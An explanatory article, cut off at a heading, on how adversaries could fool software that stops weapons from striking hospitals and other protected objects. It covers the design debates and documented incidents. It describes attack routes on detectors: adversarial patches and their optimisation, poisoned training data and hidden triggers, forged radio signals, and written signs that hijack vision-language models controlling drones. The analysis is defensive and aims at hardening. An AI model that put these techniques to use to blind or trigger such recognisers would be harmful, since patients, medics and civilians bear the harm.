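# Adversarial attacks on weapons' recognition of protected objects, and how to harden it

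## What is a protected-object recogniser, and why would a weapon carry one?

A protected-object recogniser is software that searches a weapon's sensor data for people and things that the law of war forbids attacking, such as a hospital, an ambulance or a surrendering soldier. If it finds one, it can stop or suspend the attack. The software may sit in the weapon itself or in the system that aims it. Much of the public case for building it comes from Australian defence researchers, who have argued since 2018 that it would prevent unintended attacks. An enemy may want to trigger the recogniser to save a tank, or to blind it so that a strike on a clinic goes ahead.

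The idea is part of a wider dispute over autonomous weapon systems. Under a definition close to the US Department of Defense's, these are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Sowemimo (2026) compares the Department's definition with the broader one used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also includes weapons that automate only some of the steps of finding, choosing and striking a target. A recogniser could also be used without an autonomous weapon, for example in a guided bomb that a pilot releases or in the software on a targeting officer's screen.

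A protected object is any person, place or vehicle that the law of war forbids attacking. Some carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, the emblems that mark medical units and staff. The red cross is the oldest, and *A next-generation protective emblem* traces it to the first Geneva Convention, of 1864. Many other protected objects, such as schools and soldiers with raised hands, carry no emblem, so a recogniser that detected only emblems would miss them.

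Most designs rely on a detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. (A classifier only labels an image already cropped to a single object.) *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models learn from labelled examples, can label only the kinds of object in their library, and get worse quickly when the real scene differs from the training pictures.

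A detector also gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The designer picks a confidence threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a recogniser would act on a red cross scored at 0.6 and ignore one scored at 0.4. With a lower threshold, it would find more crosses that are faint or half hidden, but it would also mistake more red awnings for crosses. A recogniser's decision to stop an attack is called a veto. A false veto stops an attack on a lawful target, and a missed protection is a failure to veto when a protected object is there. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces missed protections but increases false vetoes.

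Both errors happen naturally, but someone can also cause them deliberately. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, often in a way people would not notice or would not be fooled by. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mention the best-known case, in which small stickers on a stop sign cause a self-driving car to misread it.

### Kunduz and Yemen

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship fired on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders in English). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). The crew had meant to hit an insurgent-controlled compound about 400 metres away.

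The US military's investigation, quoted by Finger Lakes Public Radio (2016), found that the coordinates had pointed the gunship at an open field. The crew then searched by eye for a building that matched a description relayed from Afghan forces, and the hospital matched it. A crew member operating a television sensor warned that a different building might be the right one, but the discussion did not settle the matter. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, firing began at about 2:08 a.m., MSF staff started alerting US officials at about 2:19, and the attack stopped at about 2:38.

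Whether a recogniser would have prevented this depends on what it looks for. MSF had supplied the right coordinates, and the hospital was on the No Strike List, the military's database of places not to attack, but the crew had no ready access to that database in the air. A weapon that stored the list and checked its aim point against it would have had the information it needed to identify the hospital as protected.

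Accounts of the emblem conflict. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues write in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) that the hospital displayed a red crescent. U.S. Central Command's investigators found no internationally recognised symbol that the crew could readily see at night. A *New York Times* reporter, quoted by Gawker, objected that the building was brightly lit and had a large white and red flag with MSF's name on its roof. Even if the reporter is right, MSF's flag is not the emblem, so software trained only on crosses and crescents might well have missed it. Kunduz is therefore better evidence for location checks than for emblem recognition. The military's remedy also relied on location. According to its press release, *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), aircraft systems now carry the No Strike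 List from take-off.

Yemen fits the emblem argument better. Devitt and colleagues describe several attacks in which the Saudi-led coalition mistook hospitals for military targets, even though the hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent. Most of these attacks came from dynamic targeting, in which forces strike at short notice and have little time to consult lists. The same paper draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, most of them caused by human error. Troops either did not notice civilians or mistook them for fighters.

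Software could help with errors of attention because it does not tire, and U.S. Central Command names fatigue among the causes at Kunduz. But it cannot supply information the sensor never collected. Devitt and colleagues note that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and a recogniser that works from the same infrared image has the same problem. Software also does not help when the attacker means to hit the hospital, as Devitt and colleagues believe, based on *New York Times* reporting, that Russian and Syrian forces did in Syria.

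### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018) gave the idea its present form in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. Jai Galliott was an ethicist at the University of New South Wales, and Jason Scholz was chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre that runs projects for Australia's Department of Defence. In response to a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, they argued that a complete ban on AI in weapons would also rule out AI that makes weapons safer, such as a missile seeker that detects a red cross and aborts the strike.

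They call their alternative "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. People choose the target by the normal military process and pass the target data to the weapon. As it approaches, the weapon checks the target area for a short, hard-coded list: protected symbols and locations, signs of surrender (including radio beacons), and people who are out of the fight. If it detects one that people did not expect when they chose the target, it does not carry out the order, switches to a failsafe and keeps a log for later review. The software cannot pick a target or start an attack.

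Galliott and Scholz introduced the word "unexpected" partly to deal with an enemy who paints a red cross on an ammunition store, which is a form of perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection. If surveillance has already exposed the trick, the people who plan the strike can record the marking as expected, and the weapon will ignore it. This leaves the hard judgement to people, who have more time and information than a missile does. It also means that the recogniser cannot protect a real clinic that the planners have wrongly recorded as a fake.

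Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with what they call "maximally-just" AI, such as the ethical governor designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. In Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, the governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. It tests every proposed lethal response against constraints that encode the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the response is ethically permissible, it goes ahead. If not, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot does nothing, and notifies the planning software and the operator.

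Arkin's governor also works by withholding fire, but it must establish that an attack is permissible, which includes weighing expected civilian harm against military gain. MinAI only has to detect something on its list. Galliott and Scholz think that the wider reasoning is prone to fatal mistakes, especially where interests conflict, and that the narrow task is within reach of existing technology. They have a point about difficulty, but they say less about the narrow design's main drawback. A governor that cannot confirm that an attack is permissible blocks it, at least in principle, whereas a MinAI weapon that fails to detect the red cross carries out the strike as ordered, so anyone who can blind the recogniser can remove the protection it provides.

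Arkin's team built and demonstrated a prototype. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that "you never really know" whether the US military would use it.

### From trials to a product

There is little published evidence that a MinAI recogniser can work. Devitt and colleagues, again including Scholz, ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used open-source detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around tents and trucks, and around the red crosses on them. When a cross's box lay inside a tent's box, a simple rule could be used to infer that the cross was on the tent. This matters because a cross on a tent calls for a different response from a cross on a tank.

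A second set of pictures comes from trials that two Australian firms, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran for Scholz's research centre. The software labelled a person in civilian clothes with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up, and it labelled a rifle separately. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could later follow the whole sequence of someone holding a gun, dropping it and raising both hands.

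These are demonstrations, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for either set, so it does not show how often the detector missed a cross or reported one that was not there. Recognising surrender is harder than recognising a cross, and takes much more than detecting raised hands. The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, has published the objection that AI cannot yet tell whether a person has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, because this requires understanding context.

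The work led to a commercial product, Athena AI, which Cyborg Dynamics developed to identify people and places that soldiers must not target. Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, traces the concept to a paper by Scholz. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe the system's core as an object classifier for signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury. Stephen Bornstein founded Cyborg Dynamics, so this is partly an inside account. Athena AI alerts an operator, shows its confidence levels and leaves the decision to the human, so it cannot veto an attack.

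Athena AI has always marketed both speed and legal compliance. Its product sheet (Athena AI, 2023) promises faster links between sensor and weapon and better compliance with the law, and names Australian Army headquarters among its customers. Defence Connect's *Athena AI signs trio of purchase orders with US DOD suppliers* reports that the company was also promoting seeker heads for guided munitions, which would move its software from the screen into the weapon. Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems, in *Eyes at the Edge*, that Athena allows a "wave-off" if a civilian enters the strike radius, and that a human still has to authorise the strike. Bornstein also said that a government-assessed exercise had shown faster and more lawful decisions, but gave no numbers.

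The business has since been sold twice. The US firm SightLine bought it, took a new name and launched a product called Aided Target Recognition, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Launches with Software for SOCOM* (2025). Acron Technologies then bought the renamed company, according to Pulse 2.0's *Acron Technologies Acquires Sightline Intelligence to Strengthen Edge AI Defense Portfolio*.

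Alerts alone may not change people's decisions much. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets video clips of a person who turned out to hold either a weapon or a harmless device, and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried mock labels in the style of Athena AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The 54 cadets who saw clear footage chose correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for another 27 who saw a darker, blurred version. The labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference in either group. The scenes were simple and contained no emblems, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that people may rely on what they see and disregard the label. A hard-coded veto would take effect whatever the operator saw, even when the veto was mistaken.

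### What testing rules require

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reported in April 2026 that the US Department of Defense had no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian actors, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons, but that is a general check on lawfulness. The article adds that emblems and aid agencies' logos appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise.

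Without a protected-object recogniser, software trained on military patterns may pick out aid workers as targets, because they travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and use a lot of radio. An article in Just Security calls for pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present, and for commanders to certify that each system has been validated for the aid groups in the area. It also calls for the ICRC to convene a group on shared training data, a step towards the open standard that Galliott and Scholz also favour.

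Other countries do not seem far ahead. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch was still asking states, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, to set up a process to develop common good practice on testing military AI. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, agrees with the view that Australia's policy on military AI is right but thin on implementation.

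The pass/fail test would pass an algorithm that never recommended a strike, so a useful test also has to count false vetoes.

### Counting the errors

Devitt and colleagues lay out the possible outcomes in a table of eight states, based on whether a protected object is present, whether the operator perceives one, and whether the machine detects one. Because either the operator or the machine can stop the attack, a protected object is harmed only when both miss it, and a lawful strike goes ahead only when neither raises a false alarm.

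A recogniser would help a lot if its misses were unrelated to the operator's. If each missed one protected object in ten, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But darkness, dust or an infrared picture can make both miss the same object, and if the recogniser missed exactly what the operator missed, together they would still miss one in ten. With an autonomous weapon, the operator also makes the judgement earlier, when giving the order rather than at the moment of impact.

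Suppose that a force carries out 1,000 attacks and that an unexpected protected object is present in 10 of them. The recogniser catches 90% of these, or 9 attacks, and wrongly vetoes 2% of the 990 lawful attacks, or about 20. The operator has seen nothing wrong in any of the attacks, so only four of the eight states remain.

| Protected object present? | Recogniser's decision | Result | Number of attacks |
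|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Veto | Protected object spared | 9 |
| Yes | No veto | Missed protection | 1 |
| No | Veto | False veto | about 20 |
| No | No veto | Lawful strike goes ahead | about 970 |

The recogniser spares nine protected objects but also blocks about 20 lawful strikes. Fewer than a third of its roughly 29 vetoes are right, even though its error rate on lawful targets is only 2%, because lawful targets are so much more common. If just one attack in 1,000 involved an unexpected protected object, there would still be about 20 false vetoes, and only about one veto in 23 would be right. Commanders might then be tempted to switch the recogniser off.

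The harm from a false veto depends on the strike. A second look at a parked truck may only delay the strike by ten minutes, but a delay in hitting a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town could kill people, including civilians. The 90% figure also needs careful interpretation, because it has to hold for the cases that people have already missed, which are likely to be harder than a clear daylight picture of a marked tent.

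All these figures also assume that nobody is trying to fool the recogniser. Suppose the enemy paints emblems on 100 of the 990 lawful targets, and the recogniser detects 90% of them, the same rate as for real emblems. False vetoes then rise from about 20 to about 108, minus any cases where the planners already knew the emblem was false and had recorded that the target would carry it.

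## How could an adversary defeat the recogniser?

The most obvious way to exploit a recogniser is to paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. A fighter who does this wants a false veto, so that the weapon spares the truck. Others, possibly including the weapon's own user, would gain from a missed protection, in which the recogniser fails to identify a protected object. Some attacks require machine learning and a copy of the model, while others require paint or a radio transmitter.

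### Who gains from an error

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks why an army would want to deceive an enemy's AI, and describes one case that resembles an attack on a recogniser. The enemy's weapon holds its fire if it detects too many civilians around the target. Knowing this, the army uses an adversarial example to make the weapon detect dozens of civilians who are not there, and the weapon cancels a lawful strike by itself.

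Triggering a veto is harder than hiding, because a fighter must make the software assign a label from the protected list, such as "civilian" or "red cross". A soldier trying to escape detection can settle for any label other than "soldier". Kwik notes that a specific error is harder to produce than any error at all.

A party might also want an enemy weapon to hit a hospital so that the enemy takes the blame. Kwik imagines someone handing out bags with adversarial patterns at a market to make a defensive gun turret shoot villagers. The outcry could turn local people against the turret's owner and force it to withdraw a fleet of otherwise sound weapons. The plan is harder to carry out against a recogniser, because a MinAI weapon cannot choose a target. Hiding an emblem from it achieves nothing unless the people planning the strike have already picked the hospital by mistake. The party would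 have to cause that mistake too, perhaps with false intelligence, or wait for one.

The weapon's user may also want the veto to fail. *Combat Medicine*, an article from the US think tank CEPA, quotes a Ukrainian paramedic who says that markings "just identify you as a primary target" for Russian forces. An army that attacked medics on purpose would have no use for a working recogniser, but it might want one that quietly failed, so that it could tell investigators that it had taken precautions and that the software was at fault.

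The weapon's own user could defeat the recogniser without hacking it. A technician could raise the confidence threshold until only a perfect red cross passed it. A planner could record a real hospital's emblem as expected, so that a weapon built to Galliott and Scholz's design ignored the emblem. The user would presumably hold the weapon's log, and could also blame enemy interference. Kwik warns that where the law is unclear about who the attacker was, each side can accuse the other and both can deny responsibility. Boothby's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* discusses the same legal question.

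Some adversaries can benefit from any error. Kwik describes an enemy that only wants to make a system unreliable enough for its owner to stop using it. A recogniser is especially vulnerable to this because its false vetoes may already outnumber its correct ones. A fighter who fakes an emblem to save one truck may unintentionally help get the recogniser switched off, which would leave real hospitals without its protection.

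### Galliott and Scholz's reply

Galliott and Scholz write that an enemy may try to degrade, damage, destroy or deceive the recogniser. Smoke or a jammer degrades it, for example, and a laser that burns out the camera damages or destroys it. Deception leaves the equipment working but gives it something false to detect.

They answer the first three with one argument. If a target attacks the weapon's seeker in self-defence, it is not behaving as a humanitarian object would, so the recogniser was not needed. If someone disables the recogniser to cause a humanitarian disaster, that is a crime, and it can only work if people have already neglected the target's legal status.

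Ambulances in Ukraine are a counterexample to the self-defence argument. Gwara Media's *Over 70 Kharkiv ambulances have electronic warfare systems* reported in July 2026 that these vehicles carry jammers, which block the signals pilots use to steer drones and can disorient other weapons. In late March, just over 15 ambulances had them. MediaPort's *На Харківщині медики швидкої допомоги отримали 20 систем РЕБ* (2026) reported that the region's medics received 20 systems that same week. The regional governor wants every ambulance to have one and, according to UNN's *In Kharkiv region, ambulance departures without electronic warfare will be banned*, plans to keep crews without jammers out of dangerous areas. Gwara Media reports that Russian forces have destroyed 328 ambulances since 2022.

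An ambulance that jams an incoming drone to defend itself is still an ambulance. The Kharkiv case shows that protected objects do behave in a way Galliott and Scholz thought they would not. It does not show a recogniser failing, because the drones involved usually have a human pilot and no known recogniser.

The law of naval warfare allows for this too. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of that law written by legal experts and published by the ICRC, says that hospital ships may carry "purely deflective means of defence, such as chaff and flares", and should give notice of them. Chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, confuses a weapon's radar seeker, and flares draw away heat-seeking missiles.

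The argument is even weaker when a third party does the jamming. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes soldiers tending a large antenna that helps to stop Russian drones from reaching Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two jamming "domes" over the city block drones that rely on GPS or radio. A weapon that treated jamming as a sign of a hostile target would misjudge every hospital under those domes, although none of them is doing the jamming.

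The other half of the reply, about neglected legal status, leaves out the case a recogniser is meant for, which is a human mistake like the one at Kunduz. If an enemy disables the recogniser at that moment, the patients are still in danger, even though people made the first mistake.

The designer therefore has to decide what the weapon does when its recogniser cannot work. If it attacks anyway, it may hit protected objects, but if it vetoes the attack, any fighter with a jammer or a smoke grenade can trigger a false veto. In their reply, Galliott and Scholz in effect accept the risk to protected objects.

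### Copying or covering an emblem

The simplest deceptions do not involve machine learning. In September 2026 Petro Andriushchenko, the head of a Ukrainian watchdog group, alleged that Russian forces were carrying combat troops in civilian ambulances in occupied Horlivka, according to NV's *Russia deploys ambulances as military transports in occupied Horlivka* (2026). If the allegation is true, a recogniser that correctly labelled such a vehicle an ambulance would veto an attack on the troops inside.

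A better model would not solve this, because the model would already have identified the image correctly. The San Remo Manual says that a hospital ship's means of identification only help others to identify it and do not in themselves confer protected status. A recogniser can detect the mark, but legal status depends on how people are using the marked object.

Galliott and Scholz suggest that planners cross-check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that wide-area surveillance could detect a newly painted emblem. These measures could work for a building that stays in place for weeks, but they would help much less with a van painted with the emblem that morning.

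Hiding an emblem from the recogniser is just as easy. The 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that the adversarial stickers researchers designed for stop signs take a lot of effort and expertise compared with putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over. A sheet would similarly hide a red cross. But the sheet would show up in photographs, so a party that wants the world to see its enemy bomb a clearly marked hospital would need a method that makes the software miss the emblem while people can still see it.

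### The stop-sign dispute

An adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed in a scene to make a model err, could in principle defeat the recogniser. Much of the early knowledge about patches and detectors came from a dispute over stop signs in 2017 and 2018. Galliott and Scholz relied on one side of that dispute when they judged the threat to MinAI.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois printed altered stop signs, simulated a car driving past them and ran YOLO, a fast and widely used detector, on the video. The alterations made little difference to its detections.

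That same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported the opposite for a different kind of model in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. Their model misclassified it as another sign in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This was the result that newspapers covered, but the model was a classifier, and the researchers had cropped each picture to the sign before the model labelled it.

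In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as they found ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues thought that the cropping explained the difference. A close crop, resized to a standard shape, shows the sign at nearly the same size and position every time, so the pattern only has to work in that arrangement. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern appears at a slightly different place and scale in each box. The classifier also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few stickers cover much of the available information. YOLO used larger areas, including some of the scene around the sign.

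"Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs" reported in October 2017 that nobody had yet shown that a physical object could fool a detector, though it did not claim that detectors were immune. "Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors", by three of the same four researchers, demonstrated such objects two months later.

### The mathematics of a patch

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, treated the design of a pattern as a minimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses the pattern *p* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

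**average over views *v* of [ max over boxes *b* of *s*(*b*, *v*, *p*) ] + λ · *D*(*p*)**

- *v* is one view of the object, from a particular distance and angle and in a particular light. The attacker collects many views and inserts the pattern into each by computer, with the right size and slant.
- *b* is a box that the detector draws in that view.
- *s* is the detector's confidence score for the label that the attacker wants to suppress, such as "stop sign" or "red cross".
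- "Max" picks out the highest score in the view, because a single box above the confidence threshold is enough for a detection.
- The average estimates the score to expect from a new view, which matters because the attacker cannot know exactly how the camera will approach.
- *D* measures how far the pattern departs from the object's normal appearance, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying inconspicuous.

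A pattern that lowers the recogniser's average score for an emblem can still leave it detectable in some views. Suppose a red cross gets top scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three views, an average of 0.8, and a pattern changes them to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. The average halves to 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5 the recogniser still detects the cross in the third view.

To create a false detection, the attacker looks for a pattern that raises the score for "red cross" where there is no red cross.

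A pattern that must work from many views has to be much more conspicuous. Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change could hide a stop sign in one picture, but hiding it across many views took a drastic one. They printed three patterns that had all worked when digitally inserted into video. Two of the printed signs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, whose pattern was far more extreme, was more effective.

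*ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN with an obvious pattern on a stop sign. It says people would probably notice the pattern but still recognise the sign. That may be enough for a party that wants to hide a hospital only from the software, although investigators could look into a strange pattern on a red cross.

Eykholt's group also attacked object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), a full-size poster over a stop sign stopped YOLO from detecting it in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. Indoors, both figures were about 85%. The attacks worked at up to 30 feet (about 9 metres), which is very close for a missile. The group also had preliminary success with stickers that made YOLO report stop signs that did not exist.

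In their winter 2018 article, Galliott and Scholz cited the October 2017 paper as showing that Eykholt's team had confused detectors with classifiers. In fact, Lu and colleagues had written that the attack was not intended for a detector. By the time the article came out, both groups had fooled detectors, so this part of the case for MinAI was already out of date. Galliott and Scholz had better reason to doubt that one pattern could defeat a detector at every angle and range and in every light. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still describes detectors as harder to attack than classifiers, and results outside the laboratory vary widely.

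### A veto that stays on

A recogniser sees its target more than once, so how easily it can be fooled depends heavily on what it does with earlier detections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial cars commonly keep a detected traffic sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one using a fake sign needs to succeed only once.

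A recogniser whose veto stayed on once triggered would have the same property. If it took ten independent looks at the target, a patch that hides a red cross 90% of the time would hide it in all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A patch that creates a false red cross 10% of the time would succeed at least once in about 65% of approaches. Real looks resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but a lasting veto still protects hospitals better, while making false vetoes easier to cause.

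### What the attacker has to know

The minimisation is easiest in a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how each small change to the pattern would move the score, improving the pattern step by step. Eykholt and colleagues assumed such access in 2017, partly because an attacker might be able to reverse-engineer a close copy of a vehicle's model.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can see at most the model's outputs. One method is to try many variations and keep those that lower the score. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an earlier attack of this type that used up to 110,000 queries. An attacker can't run that many queries on a missile in flight, so this method requires a captured weapon that still works, or a copy of the same software.

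An adversary can instead design the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers. Lu and colleagues' digital patterns for Faster R-CNN also fooled YOLO without any changes. In 2018, a poster that Eykholt and colleagues designed to fool YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of indoor frames, but in only 40.2% of outdoor ones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports tests on seven detectors, with very strong effects when the target had the same architecture as the model used to design the patches.

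Transfer also means moving an attack from screen to print, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* cites evidence that digital gains can mostly disappear in print.

The Australian demonstration of emblem recognition used Faster R-CNN, which anyone can download. An enemy who guessed that a weapon used it could develop attacks against the standard version, though further training on emblems would make the weapon's model different. If the developers published the finished model, as Galliott and Scholz favour, the enemy could develop attacks against that model directly.

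### Unfamiliar scenes and blinded sensors

Detectors also fail without a calculated attack. *ShapeShifter* includes ordinary photographs of stop signs that a person would read correctly but the detector did not. The signs had graffiti or stickers, were in other languages, or were partly hidden. Such pictures are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data.

This is probably a bigger problem for military models. Kwik notes that labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are scarce, unlike those of dogs, and that a model might cope with a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. Medical units also vary, and Devitt and colleagues mention that they may work from tents or from buildings meant for something else.

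An adversary needs only a rough idea of what the training pictures looked like to make an object look different from them, for example with disruptive paint like the dazzle patterns navies once used on ships. The result is hard to predict, but the recogniser will more often miss a protected object than wrongly veto an attack, because a veto requires it to assign a protected label, while any other label results in a miss. Medics can also cause misses if they believe their markings attract fire and remove or cover them, which leaves the recogniser less to detect.

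A cruder method is to blind the sensor. Kwik lists smoke against laser-guided weapons, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras, and jammers against radar and GPS. Smoke that hides a tank from the seeker also hides the clinic next door. Those who use smoke also have little control over where the weapon lands, which may still be on its target, or in a field or a populated area.

Radio jamming does not stop a camera and model on board the weapon. UNITED24 Media reports that autonomous drones still strike Kyiv despite the two domes. But jamming can cut off an operator who might have called off the attack. If it blocks GPS, it can also prevent the weapon from checking its position against a list of protected sites. A city that jams GPS to protect itself could disable that check for its own hospitals.

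### Forged signals

Some designs would use radio signals to identify protected objects. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a sequence for hospitals and other fixed sites. The site sends out a radar signal. The weapon uses its own GPS position to work out where the signal comes from and checks a database for a protected site registered there. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the site, and if the tag replies, the weapon must stop its attack and leave the area.

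To obtain a false veto, a fighter would have to forge the signals or interfere with the weapon's estimate of its position. The sequence makes this difficult because the signals have to agree with each other and with the database. But Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that a missing signal is a problem, and suggest that a protected signal could automatically override all others. Under that rule, a single successful forgery could be enough to cause a false veto. Hinck and colleagues mention encryption and authentication as safeguards against misuse.

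For people on the move, they suggest fitting every hand-held weapon with a tag and treating units without tags as protected. A fighter could defeat this by removing the tag, without having to forge anything.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also act earlier, while engineers are still training the model. A model learns from what its examples have in common, so an attacker can change what it learns by slipping in altered examples, which is called poisoning. Kwik compares this to an enemy secretly altering soldiers' training programme so that they always rush to the centre of a room with a red carpet, but perform well in every exercise without one.

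The red carpet is a hidden trigger, also known as a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in the picture, and then makes the error the attacker chose. In one experiment Kwik describes, a model for reading handwritten numbers classified any number as an "8" whenever one extra pixel appeared in the corner.

According to *ODPure* (2026), a trigger can make a detector mislabel an object, fail to report it, or report a "ghost" object in an empty place. A trigger that hid a marked tent from a recogniser would cause a missed protection, and one that made it report a ghost red cross would cause a false veto.

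Triggers can look ordinary. *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier work in which a particular T-shirt made a detector overlook its wearer, and other work that used a basketball. It also notes that triggers added to images digitally often fail in the physical world, for example on traffic signs. *CIS-BA* (2025) calls research on triggers in detectors early-stage, and *DETOUR* (2026) explains that it lags behind research on classifiers because a detector has to locate objects as well as label them. Hidden triggers have been shown to be possible, but less is known about how reliable they would be on a battlefield.

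According to Kwik, an adversary could tamper with a recogniser if its developers download public data without checking it, pay outsiders to label pictures, or adapt a model that someone else has trained. A Pentagon drone project, for example, used online gig workers to label images. An adversary could also tamper with a shared, open collection of emblem pictures, like the one Just Security has called for, unless someone controlled what went into it.

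Ordinary testing is a poor defence, because the testers do not know the trigger and are unlikely to include it by chance. Kwik points out that an army could complete its legal review in good faith and still field a poisoned system. If a fleet runs on one base model, the same trigger works on all of it. Poisoning would also suit a user who wanted the veto to fail, since an error that appears only in rare scenes looks much like an accidental defect.

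### Misleading text

Vision-language models are an obvious candidate for recognising surrender, which depends on context. But because they take in both images and text and reply in text, they can follow written instructions, which most detectors cannot do. They may therefore treat words in the scene as instructions.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with misleading commands in view of drones and vehicles controlled by such models. The attack succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against a system that tracks objects from the air, in 72.8% against a simulated drone looking for a place to land, and in at least 87% against a real robotic vehicle. The researchers had no access to the models' internals, but they assumed that the attacker knew the system's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand.

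The wording alone was not enough. In one case, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but went ahead when the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours. Burbano and colleagues did not test a recogniser, but if one used this kind of model, a fighter might try a sign describing a depot as a clinic, and someone who wanted a clinic hit might try a sign calling its red cross a fake. Unlike most patches, these signs are readable, so a person looking at the image would have a fair chance of spotting the trick.

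The table compares the routes. "The attacking force" is the side that uses the recogniser.

| Route | What the attacker needs to know | Error caused | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an emblem | What the emblem looks like | False veto | The attacking force, anyone the spared target goes on to attack, and real medics if soldiers stop trusting emblems |
| Covering an emblem | Nothing about the model | Missed protection | Patients and medical staff |
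| Patch that hides an object | The model, its outputs or a similar model | Missed protection | Patients and medical staff |
| Patch that creates a false detection | The same, but for one particular label | False veto | The attacking force and anyone the spared target goes on to attack |
| Unfamiliar appearance | At most a rough idea of the training data | Usually missed protection | Mostly protected people, often without any attacker |
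| Blinding or jamming | The type of sensor or signal | Missed protection if the weapon attacks when blind, false veto if it does not | Protected people in the first case, the attacking force in the second |
| Forged radio signal | The signal's format and any secret keys | False veto | The attacking force, and real hospitals if weapons stop relying on the signal |
| Poisoned data or hidden trigger | A way into the training data or the model | Either | Depends on the error, possibly across a whole fleet |
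| Misleading text | The system's task and instructions, and how a similar model responds | Either | Depends on the error |
| User disables the veto | Nothing beyond normal access | Missed protection | Patients and medical staff |

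## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Printed patches have sometimes fooled detectors that use overhead images, but results range from a strong effect to none at all. Most researchers only test a patch digitally, by pasting it into existing photographs. The few who have printed one were mostly trying to hide a vehicle, which is a fair stand-in for hiding a marked ambulance so that a weapon fails to recognise it as protected. None of the trials described here attacked a model trained to find emblems, so they are indirect evidence of how well a patch would work against one.

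### Printed patches on real cars

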